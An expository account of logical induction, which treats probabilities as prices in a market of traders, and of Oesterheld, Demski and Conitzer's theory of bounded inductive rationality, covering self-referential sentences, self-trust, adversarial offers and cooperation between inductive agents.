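### A market in mathematical statements

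"Logical Induction" treats the reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth \$1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. The reasoner has to buy and sell shares at its listed prices. A theorem prover publishes theorems of a system such as Peano arithmetic, and by day n it has published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

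A trader is a program that places an order each day. It must be efficiently computable, which means the number of steps it takes on day n stays below some polynomial in n. For example, a trader with a limit of n³ can take up to a million steps on day 100. A trader's order may depend on the day's prices, but a tiny change in a price must change the order only slightly.

Some shares never pay out, because PA neither proves nor refutes the statement they are tied to. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore value a trader's holdings under every assignment of "true" and "false" that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. A trader exploits the market if its gains are unbounded while its losses stay bounded, across all days and all such valuations.

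Suppose PA proves "A or B" but proves neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares in A at 20 cents each and ten in B at 30 cents each, for a total of \$5. Once the prover publishes "A or B", every remaining truth assignment makes at least one of the two statements true, so the shares are worth at least \$10. If the reasoner never corrects these prices, the trader can repeat the purchase forever, using no information about which statement is true or what either one means.

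A market meets the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor.

This condition has many consequences, because a trader can profit from any pattern that a fast program can detect and the prices don't reflect. For example, suppose a slow program outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, and PA can prove this for each input separately, by running the program, but not for all inputs at once. The market learns to price "the output for input n is 0, 1 or 2" close to \$1 by day n, even if the prover needs a thousand times as long to confirm it. If no efficient method predicts the digits of π, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

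### How the market finds its prices

Traders' orders depend on the prices, and the market must set prices at which those orders earn nothing. Suppose a single trader deals in one statement. It buys four shares if the price is 0.48 or less and sells four if the price is 0.52 or more. Between those prices, its order changes steadily from buying four to selling four, reaching zero at 0.5. If the market sets the price at 0.5, the trader makes no trade and therefore no profit.

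To find such a price for any trader, one can take a proposed price and add the number of shares the trader would buy at that price, or subtract the number it would sell. A result below 0 becomes 0, and a result above 1 becomes 1. A fixed point of this rule is a price that the rule doesn't change. At that price, the trader orders nothing, buys at \$1, or sells at \$0, and it can't profit in any of these cases.

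With many statements, the rule revises a list of prices at once. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees a fixed point if the revised prices change continuously with the proposed ones, which is why traders' orders must be continuous. If a trader bought at every price below 0.5 and sold at every price of 0.5 or more, there would be no fixed point. Reflective oracles avoid the same kind of jump by answering at random.

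The prices at the fixed point may not be fractions that a program can write down, so the algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds a list of prices at which the day's order can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whichever statements are true.

This handles one trader, but there are infinitely many. The algorithm lists them by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit, and it ignores any program that exceeds its limit. It then combines the traders into one, adding another each day. The mixture includes many copies of each trader, with different budgets, and the algorithm scales down any order that could make a copy lose more than its budget. A copy of trader k with a budget of b dollars has weight 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ in the mixture.

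The prices on day n let the mixture gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars. Since ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on never exceeds 1, the mixture can never be more than \$1 ahead. The weights and budgets limit the mixture's losses from its members to \$2 in total. Trader number 3 with a budget of \$4 has a weight of 1/128, so it can never be more than 128 × (\$1 + \$2), or \$384, ahead. Every other trader has a similar limit, so none of them exploits the market.

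### Knowing today's prices

Statements about the market's prices are statements about what a program computes, so the market has to price them too. Let A be a statement whose price today is 0.8, and let B be "today's price of A is above 0.7". If the market sells B at 40 cents, a trader that looks at the price of A will buy B. Eventually the prover repeats the day's calculation and publishes B, and the trader earns 60 cents per share. The market therefore cannot keep making mistakes of this kind forever.

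The reasoner can price B correctly without simulating itself, because the same fixed point sets the prices of A and B together and the traders connect the two.

Garrabrant and colleagues' introspection theorem makes this precise for any sequence of statements, one for each day, that a program can generate efficiently. It allows a margin of error that shrinks towards zero. Suppose the margin on some day is 0.01 and the question is whether the price of A lies between 0.7 and 0.9. The market is nearly certain that the answer is yes if the price is between 0.71 and 0.89, and nearly certain that it is no if the price is below 0.69 or above 0.91. The theorem guarantees nothing for prices close to 0.7 or 0.9, such as 0.704.

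The reflection principle of Christiano and colleagues requires complete certainty, but a computable market reaches only near certainty, and only after it has had time to learn. The theorem does not show that the market has learned the connection for a given statement by a given day.

### A sentence about its own price

For every day, the diagonal lemma supplies the sentence "today's price of this sentence is below 0.5". If the price is below 0.5, the sentence is true and a share is worth \$1; otherwise it is false and the share is worth nothing. No exact price can therefore match what a share is worth.

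If the price were 0.4 every day, a trader could gain 60 cents a day by buying a share each day. If it were 0.6, a trader could gain the same amount by selling. Either trader would exploit the market, so the price has to move towards 0.5, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that it converges there.

The price has to fall just below 0.5 on some days and not on others. If it stayed at exactly 0.5, the sentence would be false every day and a trader could sell shares at 50 cents for ever. Traders respond continuously to prices, so they cannot react sharply enough to tell which side of 0.5 the price is on. The market also cannot favour one side in a way that an efficient trader could detect and use.

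If each sentence says that its own price is below 0.8, the prices approach 0.8. Traders must see about an 80% chance that the price is below 0.8, because otherwise one could profit by buying or selling. The proportion of true sentences so far repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to 80%, although this theorem doesn't show that it settles there.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to a friend with a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think this claim is: "At ten o'clock tomorrow, you will give this claim a probability below 80%." If you grow confident that the claim is true as ten o'clock approaches, you have a reason to doubt it, and if you grow confident that it is false, you have a reason to believe it. Your probability ends up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it to be below 80%.

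### Trusting later prices

The price a logical inductor gives a statement today also approaches the average price it expects to give that statement later. If a kind of statement instead reliably cost 60 cents on day n and 90 cents on day 2n, a trader could profit by buying on the first day and selling on the second.

The self-trust theorem concerns what the market would believe if it learned something about a later price. Roughly, for any probability p,

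ℙ_now(A, given that ℙ_later(A) is above p) is at least p.

If the market now prices A at 0.3 but learns that it will later price A above 0.95, it raises its current price to at least about 0.95. It defers to the later price because that price will be based on more theorems and more computation time.

This trust has a sensible exception. Let A be the sentence "the later price of this sentence is below 0.5". If the later price is exactly 0.5, A is false, so today's market assigns A a probability close to 0 conditional on that price, even though the later market will assign it 0.5. Today's market assigns A a probability of about 0.5 if the condition is only that the later price is extremely close to 0.5. The exact form of the theorem therefore uses a condition that takes effect gradually as the later price passes p.

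Löb's theorem prevents an agent that acts on proofs from trusting its own future proofs without checking them. A logical inductor bases its trust on its track record instead. PA doesn't prove its own consistency, so the probability that the inductor assigns to "PA is consistent" never approaches 0 or 1. But as n grows, the probability it assigns on day n to "PA has no proof of a contradiction up to 10ⁿ symbols long" approaches 1, and this holds for any other computable limit on length. It learns the same about ZFC, if ZFC is consistent. A program that trusted every theory until someone found a contradiction would also get these cases right. But a logical inductor also learns to reject inconsistent theories that a program can list efficiently, long before its theorem prover reaches the contradictions.

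The program at the dam must decide before next year's storms whether to trust one successor. The self-trust theorem doesn't establish whether a market of this kind will have learned enough by then. The theorem also covers only later estimates, and a successor might estimate correctly and still pursue a different goal.

### Why there is no deadline

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate how long to wait for the price of a provable statement to get close to \$1. Such a program would take any statement and any small error, and name a day after which the price stays within that error of \$1 if the statement is provable. It could be used to decide whether any statement of PA is provable, which no program can do. The method would be to run two searches side by side. The first looks for a proof, and succeeds if the statement is provable. The second looks for an error and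 a day, later than the day named for that error, on which the price is below \$1 by more than the error. If the statement isn't provable, the price converges to something below \$1, so the second search succeeds.

Changing a market's prices on finitely many days never stops it from being a logical inductor, so a market could list random prices for the first million days and still meet the criterion.

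The algorithm is far too slow to use. It tries lists of prices one after another and checks each against every assignment of "true" and "false" to the statements in the day's orders. A hundred statements have 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, about 10³⁰. Garrabrant and colleagues do not intend it for practical use, and they point out that it cannot decide which questions are worth thinking about.

Better programming could reduce the running time, but every logical inductor has to be slower than its traders. If a polynomial-time program could compute the prices, a trader could run it to find today's price of the paradoxical sentence, then buy or sell accordingly. It would gain about 50 cents each time, and it could limit its risk by waiting for each share to pay out before trading again. This trader is a version of the contrary agent, and it is ruled out only because computing the prices takes more time than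 any trader has.

The agents of Meulemans and colleagues also learn to predict themselves, even in a changing world, but they need a reflective oracle and a hypothesis that describes the whole true universe. In a market, no trader needs to describe the whole universe. One trader may use only the rule that "A" and "it is not the case that A is false" should have the same price, and another may use only the relation between a price and a statement about that price. This lets an ordinary program learn about itself, but it first learns to price statements and still needs a way to choose actions.

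### An offer that depends on the agent's choice

Scott Garrabrant pointed out in 2017 that an agent cannot rely on the market's prices to find the action with the highest expected utility, because it would need sensible prices for the outcomes of actions it does not take. Occasionally acting at random would help, but Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer do not think rationality should require it. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), they propose a standard for choices that does not need such prices.

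The Simplified Adversarial Offer illustrates the difficulty. An agent chooses between two options, the first of which pays ½. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option in this same problem, and 0 otherwise.

| What the program chooses | First option | Second option |
|---|---|---|
| First option | **½** | 1 |
| Second option | ½ | **0** |

The bold figures are the rewards the agent can actually get. In each row, the other option looks better. A deterministic agent that knew every logical fact, including its own choice, would know which row it was in and prefer the option it had not chosen. So no such agent can take the option it knows is more valuable.

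Even so, an agent that keeps choosing the first option gets ½ each time, and one that keeps choosing the second gets nothing. The agent can never get the 1 in the top row, because choosing the second option puts the agent in the bottom row. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore leave the rewards of untaken options out of their theory.

Much of the theory of learning from repeated choices instead measures regret, the difference between what an agent earned and what it would have earned by always taking some single option. In this offer, an agent can keep its average regret near zero only by randomizing, and keeping it there may reduce what the agent earns. Suppose a separate run of the program, with its own random numbers, determines what the second option pays. If the agent takes the first option half the time, both options pay 0.5 on average and it has no regret. If it takes the first option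 three quarters of the time, it earns more, 0.5625 on average. But the second option then pays 0.75 on average, so the agent appears to be making a mistake by not taking it more often.

### Tested promises

Oesterheld and colleagues consider an agent that faces a long series of choices, with rewards between 0 and 1. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. They impose two requirements:

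1. In the long run, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
2. If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its recommendation. The rewards in those tests must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

They call an agent that meets both a boundedly rational inductive agent.

In the adversarial offer, one hypothesis recommends the first option and promises ½. The agent receives exactly ½ whenever it tests this hypothesis, so the hypothesis's shortfall is always zero. The second requirement therefore allows the agent to estimate below ½ only finitely many times. Together with the first requirement, this means the agent's average reward must be at least ½ in the long run, so the share of rounds in which it doesn't take the first option must approach zero.

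A rival hypothesis recommends the second option and predicts that it will yield 1. The agent must keep testing this hypothesis, but it can do so less and less often. If it tests in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, it makes 20 tests in the first million rounds. Each test yields 0 instead of the predicted 1, so the total shortfall reaches 20, while the agent loses only 10 of the 500,000 it could have earned. The tests need not be random, and it does no harm if the offer's designer foresees them.

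The same standard also applies to uncertainty about calculations. Suppose an agent can take either 0.6 or the value of the 10¹⁰⁰th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Standard theory requires it to work out the digit. An inductive agent that faces a series of such bets, on digits it can't predict, learns to value each digit at ½ and takes the 0.6.

Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent by having hypotheses compete for control in an auction each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, but it cannot bid more than it owns. The winner chooses the option, pays its bid and receives the reward. The hypothesis that promises ½ recovers its bid, while the one that promises 1 loses its entire bid.

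Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so that it eventually has enough for another test. In one version, hypothesis number i receives 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit, but the allowances of all hypotheses over the first million rounds add up to about 24. Over those rounds, the agent's estimates can exceed its rewards by at most that amount in total.

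*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), a shorter account of logical induction, limits traders by their running time. Oesterheld and colleagues limit hypotheses in the same way. The auction needs only slightly more time than the hypotheses do. It can't need less, because that would allow another contrary program. A hypothesis with time to compute the agent's choice could always recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never follow the recommendation, so it could never test the promise.

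As with logical induction, the requirements apply only in the long run. They also concern only the reward in the present round, and the agent must keep trying options that seem bad. These requirements are reasonable if a bad choice loses at most 1 unit of reward and the next round goes ahead as before. They would suit the dam program poorly, because it cannot safely test the hypothesis that it should shut every gate in a flood.

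Two inductive agents can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each considers only the present round. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any outcome that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves, some pair of inductive agents settles arbitrarily close to it. With the payoffs used for FairBot, mutual cooperation is one such outcome, but so is a mixture in which the agents defect most of the time. The theory does not determine which outcome the agents reach.

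Cooperation lasts only if a hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises slightly more than the 2 from mutual cooperation fails its tests. A test yields 3 if the other agent cooperates in that round and 1 if it defects, so the hypothesis fails only if the other agent defects in about half of the test rounds or more. If the two agents choose their test rounds independently, each will usually find the other cooperating, so the hypothesis will pass its tests and both agents will learn to defect.
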